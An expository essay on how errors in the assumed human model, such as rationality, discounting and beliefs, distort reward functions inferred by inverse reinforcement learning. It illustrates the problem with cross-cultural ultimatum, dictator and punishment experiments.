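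The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error under the lenient standard. Suppose a dictator most wants to keep everything, would next prefer an even split, and least wants to give everything away. Confused by the instructions, the dictator keeps everything 60 per cent of the time, splits evenly 15 per cent of the time and gives everything away 25 per cent of the time. The algorithm correctly infers that keeping everything is best, but wrongly ranks giving everything away above an even split. This theorem covers random error and any bias that leaves the best option as the most frequent choice, but not a bias that makes a worse option the most frequent, such as annotators' liking for confident but wrong answers.

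Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. The true β may depend on the person's reward function, but not on the situation. If someone chooses carefully at home (β = 2) and carelessly at work (β = 0.5), and the analyst assumes β = 1 throughout, a true difference of one point in reward looks like two points at home and half a point at work. A machine that trades one off against the other will then give home four times too much weight relative to work.

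The maximum-entropy model, in which people value some randomness in their choices for its own sake, differs from the Boltzmann model only when people make a sequence of choices. Skalse and Abate give the example of a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Somebody who might miss a connection may prefer the direct train, and the maximum-entropy model roughly captures this caution. The Boltzmann model assumes that people value each option as if they would make no later mistakes, so an algorithm that uses it may infer a dislike of changing trains. If the person follows the maximum-entropy model, the algorithm can get even the best policy wrong.

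A responder's dislike of unequal payoffs is part of R*, so unselfishness does not count as an error in any of these theorems. But if an engineer considers only reward functions of the responder's own money, R* is not among them, and the guarantees no longer apply.

### Small errors with large effects

Two reward functions are either equivalent or not, but an engineer might accept an answer that is nearly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward functions that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, and those that rank them in reverse order are at distance 1.

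Skalse and Abate first consider small errors in the policy, which can come from any flaw in the human model that barely changes its predictions, or from estimating behaviour from a limited sample. Such errors are safe only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model, meaning one in which a slight change in rewards changes behaviour only slightly, has this property. For example, if β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks A over B 50.25 per cent of the time when A is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75 per cent of the time when B is worth 0.01 more. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

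This result is less alarming than it sounds because, as Skalse and Abate point out, they prove there is a problem only for people who are almost indifferent between everything. When A and B differ by a full point, the person picks A 73 per cent of the time if A is better and 27 per cent if B is better, so a small error won't confuse the two cases.

The results on discounting are harder to dismiss. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance between the true and inferred reward functions can reach at least 0.5, which they consider very large. This holds for all three standard models whenever actions affect what happens next. In 2022 they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct answer.

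An invented example shows how a small error of this kind can lead to a large error in the inferred preferences. A person can pay 900 coins today to receive 1,000 next year, and values next year's coins at 90 per cent of today's, so the deal is worth nothing before paperwork. The person slightly enjoys the paperwork, which is worth one coin, and accepts 73 per cent of the time (with β = 1). An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 91 per cent, one percentage point too high, values the deal at ten coins before paperwork. To explain the 73 per cent acceptance rate, the analyst has to conclude that the person dislikes the paperwork by nine coins.

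Discount factors are hard to get right because published estimates vary widely. All three models also assume that people discount by the same factor at every step, while much of the evidence suggests that people discount the near future more steeply. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for that kind of discounting.

They also prove that if the algorithm is even slightly wrong about how the person thinks actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward function can be very far from the true one. For example, suppose a selfish proposer in the ultimatum game chooses between an even split of ten coins, which is certain to be accepted, and an offer that keeps eight. The proposer thinks the greedier offer has a 60 per cent chance of acceptance, so it is worth 4.8 coins on average and the even split is slightly better. An analyst who puts the chance at 65 per cent calculates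 5.2 coins instead and wrongly infers that the proposer has a taste for fairness worth 0.4 coins, an amount that grows if the analyst overestimates the chance by more.

Economists have long faced the same problem. Rawat and Rust explain that preferences, beliefs and discounting cannot all be inferred from behaviour without further restrictions. To get around this, economists usually assume that people's beliefs are accurate, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

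### What the theorems leave open

A human model fails these tests if even one permitted reward function leads to a large error, so the theorems don't show how large the error usually is. Simulations can measure that. But the results on discounting and beliefs don't depend on a few unusual reward functions. Skalse and Abate argue that the underlying ambiguity affects every reward function, so assumptions about which true reward functions are likely would not remove the problem.

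The theorems also assume unlimited data, so gathering more observations can't fix the failures they describe. Even a model that meets the theorems' conditions may do badly on a small sample.

Skalse and Abate's analysis is also limited for economic games because it covers one person in an environment with fixed rules, not two people who respond to each other or pooled data from people who differ. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies interacting players, one of whom trades reward against randomness. Data from a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to identify that player's reward function. The paper therefore seeks a reward function that preserves how the player responds to others, but such data may be insufficient even for this weaker goal.

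### Adding assumptions and evidence

The most direct response to these results is to consider fewer reward functions. Skalse and Abate show that some of their negative theorems no longer apply if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome, because redistribution is then impossible. The theorem on discounting also no longer applies if only one step in the environment carries any reward. These restrictions help only if the person's true reward function satisfies them, and even then they don't guarantee robustness.

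Analysts can also infer one unknown by assuming or measuring another. Rawat and Rust note that in tennis it is reasonable to assume the server wants to win the game, and to infer the server's beliefs from the server's choices. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter could do the reverse by asking proposers how likely they think each offer is to be refused. Their answers would help separate generosity from fear of refusal.

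Watching people in several environments is another source of evidence. Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can reduce the ambiguity in the reward function, but they assumed that the maximum-entropy model was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that observing more tasks need not help when the planner is unknown, since an agent that minimizes the opposite reward function behaves just like one that maximizes the original in every task.

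Evidence about how people decide could break such ties. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls the bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the better hand. Her call is therefore consistent with two opposite reward functions. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would show which one she has, provided that the observer could tell what each piece of information meant to her.

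## Bargaining experiments in fifteen small-scale societies

Twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies and found large differences in what proposers offered and what responders refused. A proposer may offer more out of generosity or for fear of refusal, and a responder may refuse because they object to the offer or by mistake. An algorithm would have to distinguish between these explanations to learn people's values from their choices.

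### Offers and refusals

The researchers visited three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of small farmers. In total, 564 pairs played the ultimatum game. The researchers checked that players understood the rules and generally excluded those who did not.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results. The figures below come from the fuller tables Henrich and colleagues published in 2005.

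| Society | Pairs | Average offer | Refusals, all offers | Refusals, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
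| Aché (Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 19 | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 3 of 8 (invented offers) |

Students offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, most often exactly half, and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

The Lamalera row needs careful reading because responders there saw 20 offers, ranging from 10 to 50 per cent, that the anthropologist Michael Alvard had made up. He did this because most proposers offered half or more, and their offers would have shown little about what responders would refuse. The team later decided to stop deceiving players. Alvard also used packs of cigarettes instead of money so that the game would not look like gambling.

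Proposers in all fifteen societies usually offered more than the smallest possible amount, contrary to the selfishness axiom. Responders, however, often behaved as the axiom predicts. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30 per cent, and responders refused only one. Almost half of Tsimane offers were at or below 30 per cent, and responders accepted them all. Aché responders also accepted every offer, but this is weaker evidence of selfishness because hardly any Aché proposers made low offers.

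### Can random error explain the refusals?

Perhaps responders everywhere want only money, and those who refuse it are making mistakes. The Boltzmann formula shows how far this explanation can go. If reward is money alone, refusing is worth 0 and accepting x coins out of ten is worth x, so

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · x))

The probability of refusal is one half when β is 0, whatever the offer, and lower for any higher β, so the modeled responder accepts two coins at least half the time. A β close to 0 allows frequent refusals of low offers, but also of even splits. If students refuse two coins half the time, β would have to be 0, which implies that they refuse five coins half the time too, but they actually accept nearly all even splits.

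The same calculation can be done for the Shona, who farm in Zimbabwe. Shona responders refused 6 of 13 offers of 20 per cent or less, but only 3 of 105 higher offers. If we simplify by treating every low offer as two coins and every higher offer as an even split of five, the seven acceptances and six refusals of low offers give β = ln(7/6) / 2 = 0.077 per coin. With this β, responders would refuse about 40 per cent of even splits, or more than 40 of the 105 higher offers.

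An analyst could instead fit β to the higher offers. This gives 0.71 per coin and implies that responders refuse 20 per cent of low offers, or between two and three of the 13. If that were the true rate, they would by chance refuse six or more about 3 per cent of the time. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Shona's choices, but 13 low offers are too few to rule it out.

The money-only account still fails if β varies among responders, because the careless ones would make most of the refusals and would refuse even splits almost as often as low offers. Adding a dislike of inequality fits much better. With β = 0.7 and a weight of α = 0.3 on being behind, the formula predicts that the Shona refuse 47 per cent of two-coin offers and 3 per cent of even splits, close to what they did. But this fit doesn't test the theory, because two adjustable numbers can easily match two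 refusal rates.

The data on the Hadza, who live by foraging, are inconclusive. They refused 9 of 21 low offers and 4 of 34 higher ones. For responders who care only about money, the formula with β = 0.3 predicts about 7 and 6 refusals, and the difference could be due to chance. Many groups provide even less evidence. In the largest Hadza camp, responders refused four of five low offers, but there is a 19 per cent chance that people tossing a coin would refuse at least four. The published counts also vary. In Ecuador, where the Achuar and the Quichua played together, the 2001 article lists two refusals under the Quichua and none under the Achuar, and the 2005 article reverses these counts.

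### The income-maximizing offer

Even a proposer who wants only money should avoid low offers if responders tend to refuse them. The income-maximizing offer is the one that would earn a proposer the most on average, given how often responders in the group refuse offers of each size.

Suppose responders accept two coins out of ten half the time, three coins 80 per cent of the time, four coins 95 per cent of the time and five coins always. A proposer who offers two coins keeps eight if the responder accepts, and so earns four on average. Offering three earns 5.6, offering four earns 5.7 and offering five earns 5. Offering four coins earns the most on average, so a proposer who offers 40 per cent might not be acting out of generosity.

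Henrich and colleagues estimated the income-maximizing offer from the refusals in each group. To see how much the estimates depended on chance, they resampled their data 1,000 times and repeated the calculation. The average offer was above the income-maximizing one in all or nearly all samples for the Achuar, Shona, Orma and Sangu herders, and in about 99 per cent for the Machiguenga and Mapuche. The evidence was weaker for the Hadza, whose average offer was higher in about 74 per cent of samples. The Sangu farmers' offers were roughly income-maximizing.

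The estimates are uncertain because a few more or fewer refusals can change them a lot. In four groups, including the Tsimane and the Aché, nobody refused an offer, so the researchers had no refusals to base an estimate on. They think responders there would probably have accepted much less than proposers offered.

Proposers who offered more than the income-maximizing amount were not necessarily being generous. The researchers calculated that amount from the refusals they counted afterwards, and the proposers had to decide without knowing those numbers.

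### The same offer under different beliefs

Henrich and colleagues give the example of a proposer who is sure that the responder will accept 40 per cent, and thinks that an offer of 10 per cent has a two-in-three chance of being accepted. With ten coins at stake, the safe offer leaves the proposer six. The low offer leaves nine if it is accepted and nothing if it is rejected, so it also yields six on average. A selfish proposer who doesn't mind risk would be indifferent between the two.

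Now suppose that 82 out of 100 such proposers choose the safe offer. With β = 1 per coin, this means that it is worth 1.5 coins more to them than the low offer. How much of this is generosity depends on what they believe:

| Believed chance that the responder accepts 10% | Average earnings from the 10% offer | Earnings from the 40% offer | Value of generosity needed to explain the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
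| 50% | 4.5 coins | 6 coins | 0 |
| 67% | 6 coins | 6 coins | 1.5 coins |
| 90% | 8.1 coins | 6 coins | 3.6 coins |

The proposers' choices are the same in every row. If they think that half of responders would refuse a lower offer, self-interest alone explains their choices. If they think that hardly anyone would, they are giving up 2.1 coins on average to make the safe offer, so they must value generosity more than this loss. A machine bargaining on their behalf would need to distinguish between these cases, because in a game where the other player couldn't refuse, selfish proposers would want it to give nothing and generous ones would want it to give something.

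Risk aversion could also make a selfish proposer choose the safe offer. To test this, Henrich and colleagues assumed that a sum of x dollars has a utility of x raised to some power. A power of 1 means indifference to risk, and lower powers mean more risk aversion. They calculated how risk-averse proposers would have to be for the average offer to be the best one.

Except among the Hadza and the Sangu farmers, the risk aversion needed to explain the offers was implausibly high. Even among the Shona, the least extreme of the remaining groups, a proposer this cautious would accept four cents for certain in place of a 50% chance of nine dollars. This implies a power utility function with an exponent of about 0.13. With the exponent of 0.88 that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in laboratory experiments, the same gamble is worth about $4.09. The researchers also measured risk attitudes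 directly by offering gambles to the Mapuche and the Sangu. People in both groups tended to seek risk, and their attitudes did not predict their offers.

Pessimism about refusals fits the data better. Each of the 1,000 random samples represented a belief that a proposer might reasonably hold about refusals, and each belief had its own income-maximizing offer. Among the Machiguenga, the average offer was 26 per cent, and the highest income-maximizing offer in any sample was 25 per cent. The two figures were 33.5 and 33 for the Mapuche, 43 and 40 for the Orma, and 44 and 40 for the Shona. Proposers offered just above the highest amount that responders might refuse, as if they expected the worst. Such caution is common when people don't know the odds, and economists call it ambiguity aversion. Many of the offers are therefore consistent with proposers who wanted money and were pessimistic about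 refusals.

The proposers may still have been generous, but their offers can't establish it. The dictator game provides better evidence because the recipient can't refuse. The researchers ran it in three societies, where gifts averaged 31 per cent of the stake among the Orma, 20 among the Hadza and 32 among the Tsimane. Few or no players gave nothing, although that is the most common choice among students.

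These gifts were 70, 60 and 86 per cent as large as the same groups' ultimatum offers. The gap was largest among the Hadza, who refused most often, and smallest among the Tsimane, who never refused. This would fit proposers starting from an amount they were willing to give anyway and adding to it for fear of refusal. With only three groups, the pattern could be a coincidence, and dictator gifts also change easily with how the experimenter presents the game.

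### Two groups facing the same responders

In Conambo, a community in the Ecuadorian Amazon, Achuar and Quichua people live together and often intermarry. John Patton paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same pool of responders and the same actual risk of refusal. The Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25 per cent.

Different actual refusal rates cannot explain the gap between the Achuar's and the Quichua's offers, but different beliefs about refusal could, since nobody asked the proposers what they expected. The Achuar would have had to be very pessimistic about low offers being accepted, though. Their average offer was 12 percentage points above the highest income-maximizing offer in any of the 1,000 samples, while the Quichua's average was below it. Generosity or a norm of sharing is a more natural explanation for the Achuar's offers, although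 the comparison is based on only 14 Achuar and 15 Quichua proposers.

The difference in generosity between the two groups may not have been permanent. In a comment published with the 2005 article, the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith passed on an update from Patton. The groups belonged to rival political coalitions, and the Achuar coalition was the more stable one at the time of the games. When the other coalition later became more stable, the difference in generosity reversed too. An algorithm that had inferred a fixed Achuar taste for giving from the first games would have failed to predict this reversal.

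### Refusing more than half

The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. The two groups refused 18 offers, only four of which were for 20 per cent or less.

Neither a desire for money nor a dislike of inequality can explain these refusals. Someone who wants money should prefer six coins to nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who accepts six coins of ten ends up two ahead, so accepting is worth 6 − 2δ, where δ is the weight on being ahead. Since δ is below 1, accepting is worth more than four coins, and refusing is worth nothing. An analyst who fits this formula to the Au would have to treat every refusal of a large offer as an accident. But such accidents should become rarer as offers rise towards half, and the researchers found no such tendency in either group.

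Henrich and colleagues attribute the refusals to gift-giving customs among the Au and Gnau. Accepting a gift, even an unsolicited one, creates a strong obligation to reciprocate. The giver can choose when and how, for example by demanding support in a political alliance. Until the receiver reciprocates, they have lower status than the giver. People therefore often refuse very large gifts, and the responders may have refused large offers for the same reason.

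A reward function could include this as a penalty for being in debt. To explain the refusal of six coins, the penalty would have to exceed the value of six coins. But it isn't clear that the penalty belongs in the reward function, since no proposer in an anonymous game could collect the debt. Responders may dislike the feeling of owing something, which is a value. They may have doubted that the game was anonymous, which is a belief. Or they may have followed a rule that serves them well in daily life, without working out whether it applied to the game.

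The second possibility is serious. Roger Sullivan and Henry Lyle, also commenting on the article, pointed out that the three groups with the highest refusal rates, the Au, the Gnau and the Hadza, were those the researchers had described as having almost no privacy. A player who expects others to learn of their choice might sensibly give up a day's wages to avoid an unknown obligation. If so, the refusal reveals an ordinary preference, combined with a belief that the experimenter did not intend the player to hold.

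In a second round of experiments, Henrich and colleagues found that people in many places outside New Guinea also refused large offers.

### Playing a familiar game

In their 2001 article, Henrich and colleagues suggested that players faced with a strange experiment looked for something like it in their daily lives and behaved accordingly. The clearest case is the Orma, herders in Kenya, who played the public goods game with Jean Ensminger. They recognized it at once as a *harambee*, a village collection to build something like a school or a road, and began calling it "the harambee game". On average they contributed 58 per cent of their money, and a quarter of them contributed everything.

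In a real *harambee*, the Orma expect wealthier households to give more. Wealthier players also contributed more in the experiment, and wealth was the only trait that predicted contributions once the researchers took age, education and income into account. But wealthier players did not make larger offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not associate with a *harambee*.

An algorithm trained only on contributions and wealth in the public goods game would infer that rich Orma care more about other people's payoffs than poor Orma do. It would then wrongly predict that the rich are also more generous in the ultimatum game. A better explanation is that both groups follow a rule about how much each person should give to a village collection. A reward function can include such a rule, as Krupka and Weber's formula shows, but only if its inputs identify the situation as a collection.

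Even then, the data may not show why players followed the rule. Ensminger notes that villages enforce *harambee* contributions strictly, while nobody punished low contributions in the experiment. Players may have valued contributing for its own sake, or acted from a habit they had formed under enforcement.

Other groups' choices also resembled their daily lives. Lamalera whalers, who offered the most, divide each whale into fixed parts for the crew, the sailmaker and other members of the community. Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find and share. The Hadza, whose offers were low and often refused, share meat too, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak it home.

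Such parallels are easy to find after seeing the results, and closer measurements do not always support them. Smith pointed out that Hadza in small camps share more food between households than those in large camps, but made smaller ultimatum offers. Their most common offer was 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in large camps. Among the Aché, people who shared more food were no more generous in the games. Henrich and colleagues report that most players did not spontaneously connect the games with anything in their lives when interviewed afterwards.

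### What predicts a group's offers

To explain the differences between groups, the researchers ranked the societies on two scales. The first, payoffs to cooperation, measures how much people depend on working with others outside their close family. It is low for the Machiguenga, whose families are almost self-sufficient, and high for the whalers of Lamalera. The second, market integration, combines how much people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how many levels of political authority they have. These three measures are so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them.

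The researchers then fitted a line to the groups' average offers:

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 · (payoffs to cooperation) + 0.012 · (market integration)

For Lamalera, with scores of 7 and 9, the equation predicts an offer of 52 per cent, compared with the actual 57. For the Machiguenga, with scores of 1 and 4.5, it predicts 34 per cent, compared with 26. Together the two scales account for 47 per cent of the variance in average offers between groups. (The 2001 article reported 68 per cent with an earlier version of the scales.)

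Offers were higher where people traded more, which surprised people who expect markets to make people selfish. Henrich and colleagues suggest that frequent trade may teach people to expect fair dealing from strangers, but they say they cannot tell whether trade causes the higher offers. Groups that already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade.

The scores are also subjective. The field researchers produced most of them by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order. Swapping neighbouring ranks in the analysis made little difference, but larger changes could matter. Henrich and colleagues scored the Achuar 5 for payoffs to cooperation in a preprint of the 2005 article, but 1 in the published table. The equation predicts an Achuar offer of 31 per cent with the published score and 40 per cent with the earlier one, which is much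 closer to the actual 43 per cent.

### Why group averages say little about individuals

Sex, age, education and relative wealth did not predict offers across the whole sample once the researchers controlled for differences between groups. Sex, age and relative wealth also did not predict which responders would refuse. There were a few exceptions within groups, such as higher offers from Orma who worked for wages, but no trait mattered consistently.

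Group membership accounted for about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, so most of the variation was between members of the same group. As with Andreoni and Miller's students, one reward function for a whole group would describe many of its members badly.

Offers sometimes depended on a smaller group than the researchers had assumed. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of an offer was the player's village. Market contact didn't explain the differences, since villages nearer the market town were no more generous. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi asked why, if trade works by changing individual preferences, it should explain differences between societies but not between the people within them. Henrich and colleagues replied that people may copy successful neighbours, so if traders do well, a whole community can adopt their attitudes, including members who never go to market.

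Individuals were also less consistent across games than groups were. In the six societies where the researchers compared ultimatum offers with public goods contributions, the group averages had a correlation of 0.79. But Smith noted that among the Tsimane and the Aché, a person's choice in one game did not predict their choice in the other. This makes it harder to infer a person's general concern for others from a single game.

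### Objections to the experiments

The experiments varied between societies. Some researchers told players that the money belonged to the pair, while others said it belonged to the proposer. Some paid players a fee for turning up. Kim Hill explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to the way they share the fat of hunted animals, and Patton called people together as if for a *minga*, a communal work party.

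Richard Sosis, an anthropologist who had run similar games, warned that such procedural details can matter. He once let students eat pizza together before an experiment on trust, and they trusted each other much more than other groups of similar students had. He ranked the fifteen societies by average offer and found that players in those near the top were more likely to have received a fee, heard the rules as a group or talked beforehand.

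Henrich and colleagues replied that Sosis had left out a group of students in Los Angeles, who heard the rules individually and still offered 48 per cent. The researcher who tested them had used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, who offered 26 per cent, and the Mapuche, who offered 34 per cent. Half of the Machiguenga had heard the rules together and half individually, and their offers did not differ. Procedure is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but these comparisons do not cover every group.

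Another objection, from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and Thalia Gigerenzer, was that players were anonymous to each other but not to the experimenter, who was often a wealthy outsider they may have been trying to impress. Henrich and colleagues answered that players in small-scale societies mostly offered less than students did, although they knew the experimenter better. The time an experimenter had spent with a group also had no consistent relation to its offers. In one test among the Mapuche, cooperation did not differ between games run by the foreign anthropologist and those run by a Mapuche experimenter, but it was lower when a local man from another ethnic group ran the game.

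Christophe Heintz questioned the inference from choices to preferences. In everyday life people meet again and hear about each other's behaviour, so they usually benefit from building a good reputation. Heintz argued that players follow this rule of thumb even in an anonymous game, where it doesn't benefit them. Their generosity would then come from how they decide, and wouldn't show whether they value other people's gains. Henrich and colleagues countered that people in small communities, where reputation matters most, should then refuse low offers especially often to avoid looking weak. In many of these communities they hardly ever did. This is a good argument against one universal rule, but it doesn't exclude Heintz's proposal that different places have different rules.

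### The 2010 follow-up

The second round of experiments addressed several of these objections. The researchers used a standard script and had it translated back from each local language to check the wording. They gathered players in the same way everywhere, paid everyone a fee for turning up, and used only money as stakes. In their 2005 reply to critics, Henrich and colleagues reported that average ultimatum offers in the new data ranged from 25 to 51 per cent. The Hadza and the Tsimane, whose first experiments had differed most from the new procedure, played much as they had before.

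Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues published the main analysis in 2010 as *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. It covers fifteen populations, some of them new, and three games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a game in which an outsider can pay to punish an unfair division. The researchers replaced the earlier rankings of market integration with the share of a household's calories that was bought rather than grown, hunted or gathered.

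People in more market-integrated communities again made fairer offers. Followers of a world religion (Islam or Christianity) also tended to offer more than followers of local religions, though not in every game. People in larger communities punished unfair offers more. The better measurements make the link between markets and fairness more credible than the 2005 rankings did. But no experimenter assigned people to markets or religions, so the study cannot show whether trade makes people fairer or fair-minded communities trade more.

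## Punishment experiments across societies

In the bargaining games, players usually made only one decision. People who work together for longer also respond to how others in the group have just treated them, so an algorithm that learns from their choices needs data on that treatment. The problem is easy to see in public goods games with punishment, where some players pay to punish the people who contribute most.

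### The game and its payoffs

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were similar in age and background, and most did not know each other. They played in groups of four that stayed together throughout. In every round, each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group gained 0.6. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

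Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, players saw each other's contributions and could then give each of the other players up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Everyone decided at the same time, and nobody learned who had punished them.

Suppose A and B contribute 20 tokens each, C contributes 10 and D contributes nothing. The project then holds 50 tokens and pays 20 to each player. A gives D three points for free riding, and D gives A two.

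| Player | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | Cost of punishing | Loss from others' points | Final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 2 | 9 | 29 |

D's two points are antisocial punishment, which means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed as much as oneself or more.

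The selfishness axiom predicts no punishment. In the last round, punishing costs money and there are no later rounds to influence, so nobody does it. Threats to punish in the round before are therefore not credible, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. But even selfish players may contribute if they expect punishment. Withholding a token gains 0.6, so a player earns more by contributing if they expect more than 0.2 deduction points for each token withheld.

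### Results from 16 cities

Players in every city punished free riders, and by similar amounts. In Boston, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens on someone who had contributed up to ten tokens less than they had, and 2.74 on someone who had contributed at least eleven less. Antisocial punishment, in which the person punished had contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied much more between cities. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

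Contributions also varied, as these averages out of 20 tokens show for nine of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the tokens in Athens to 90 per cent in Boston. The option to punish raised contributions in eleven of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Melbourne's students contributed the least without punishment but ranked eighth with it, so contributions in one version of the game do not always predict contributions in the other.

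Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The same was true of groups within a city. Among groups that started at the same level, one more point of antisocial punishment on average went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds. But punishment is unlikely to be the whole cause. Players in cities with heavy antisocial punishment contributed less even in the first round, before anyone could be punished. Those students may have expected the punishment, or expected each other to contribute less.

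Herrmann and colleagues also compared the results with two national indicators, the strength of civic norms and a rating of the rule of law. They measured civic norms by how strongly people in surveys condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Antisocial punishment was heavier where either indicator was weak, and this held for each indicator when the analysis included both. Stronger civic norms also went with harsher punishment of free riders. But the indicators vary only between countries, while the statistical tests treated each group of four as independent evidence, so the tests probably overstate how certain these links are. The direction of cause is also unknown.

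*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), a meta-analysis of 83 studies in 18 societies, reached a compatible result. It found that punishment raises contributions more in countries where people trust each other. Its data include most of the 16 cities, so it is only partly a separate test.

### Punishment in one-off games

In a ten-round game, people may punish a free rider because they expect to gain if that person contributes more in later rounds. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, removed this motive by having people play only once. They tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Accra, with stakes of one day's local wage.

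In the first game, the ultimatum game, responders said in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, from nothing to the whole stake in steps of 10 per cent. This recorded their responses even to offers that proposers rarely make. Overall, 56.5 per cent of responders refused an offer of 10 per cent. The refusal rate for that offer was below 15 per cent in five populations and above 60 per cent in four.

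In the second game, an outsider can punish. If the stake is $100, the first player decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A third player has $50 and can pay $10 to have $30 taken away from the first. If the first player gives $10 and the third punishes, the three players end up with $60, $10 and $40. The third player was not harmed and gets nothing in return for punishing.

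Two thirds of third players were willing to pay to punish a first player who gave nothing. The share was about 28 per cent among the Tsimane and the Hadza and over 90 per cent among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. The Boltzmann formula turns these shares into values. Take $10 as the unit of reward and set β to 1. If two thirds punish, punishing is worth ln(2) = 0.69 units more than not punishing. Since it costs one unit, the punishment itself must be worth 1.69. The same calculation gives 0.06 units for the Tsimane and the Hadza and at least 3.2 for the Gusii and the Maragoli. (These are group figures, which may combine people who always punish with people who never do.)

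Differences between populations accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in the lowest offer that responders would accept and 38 per cent of the variation in the lowest offer that third parties would leave unpunished. Age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of these differences. Populations that punished more as third parties also gave more in the dictator game.

Refusing a large offer, as the Au and the Gnau did in the earlier experiments, is closer to antisocial punishment. In six of the 14 non-student populations in the 2006 study, responders became more likely to refuse as offers rose from half the stake towards all of it. In two populations, about half the responders refused an offer of the whole stake.

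### Why people punish cooperators

A taste for antisocial punishment would not in itself violate Boltzmann rationality. A deduction point costs the punisher one token and the target three. If a player values each token a rival loses at w tokens of their own, a point is worth 3w − 1 tokens to them, which is positive when w is above one third. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion explains antisocial punishment less well, because a punisher who contributed less than the target has already earned more, and each point widens that lead by two tokens.

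Revenge is the explanation with the most direct support. In the 16-city data, players punished cooperators more if they had been punished in the previous round. The effect was highly significant in seven cities, weakly significant in two, and not significant in the other seven. Players couldn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could reasonably suspect the high contributors.

Antisocial punishment occurs even in the first round, so revenge can't be its only motive. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point this out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* and suggest that some players punish to gain status. They also note that the lowest contributor sometimes punishes the second lowest, apparently to get that player to contribute more while continuing to free ride.

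*Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment* reanalyses the same data, taking revenge into account. Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019) sorted players into types with a statistical model that included the punishment each player had received in the previous round. Players punished more after being punished, but even after accounting for this, about a third tended to punish teammates more the further those teammates' contributions exceeded their own. This is hard to explain as an attempt to make the teammates contribute more. Such players made up over half of the students in Muscat and Riyadh and under a fifth in Nottingham and Copenhagen. In the published version, Bruhin and colleagues (2020) put 30 per cent of players in this type. Another 52 per cent punished only free riders, and 18 per cent never punished.

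The type describes a tendency, not a fixed rule. In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2025) reanalyzed the 16-city data and found that free riders who punish cooperators punish other free riders even more often.

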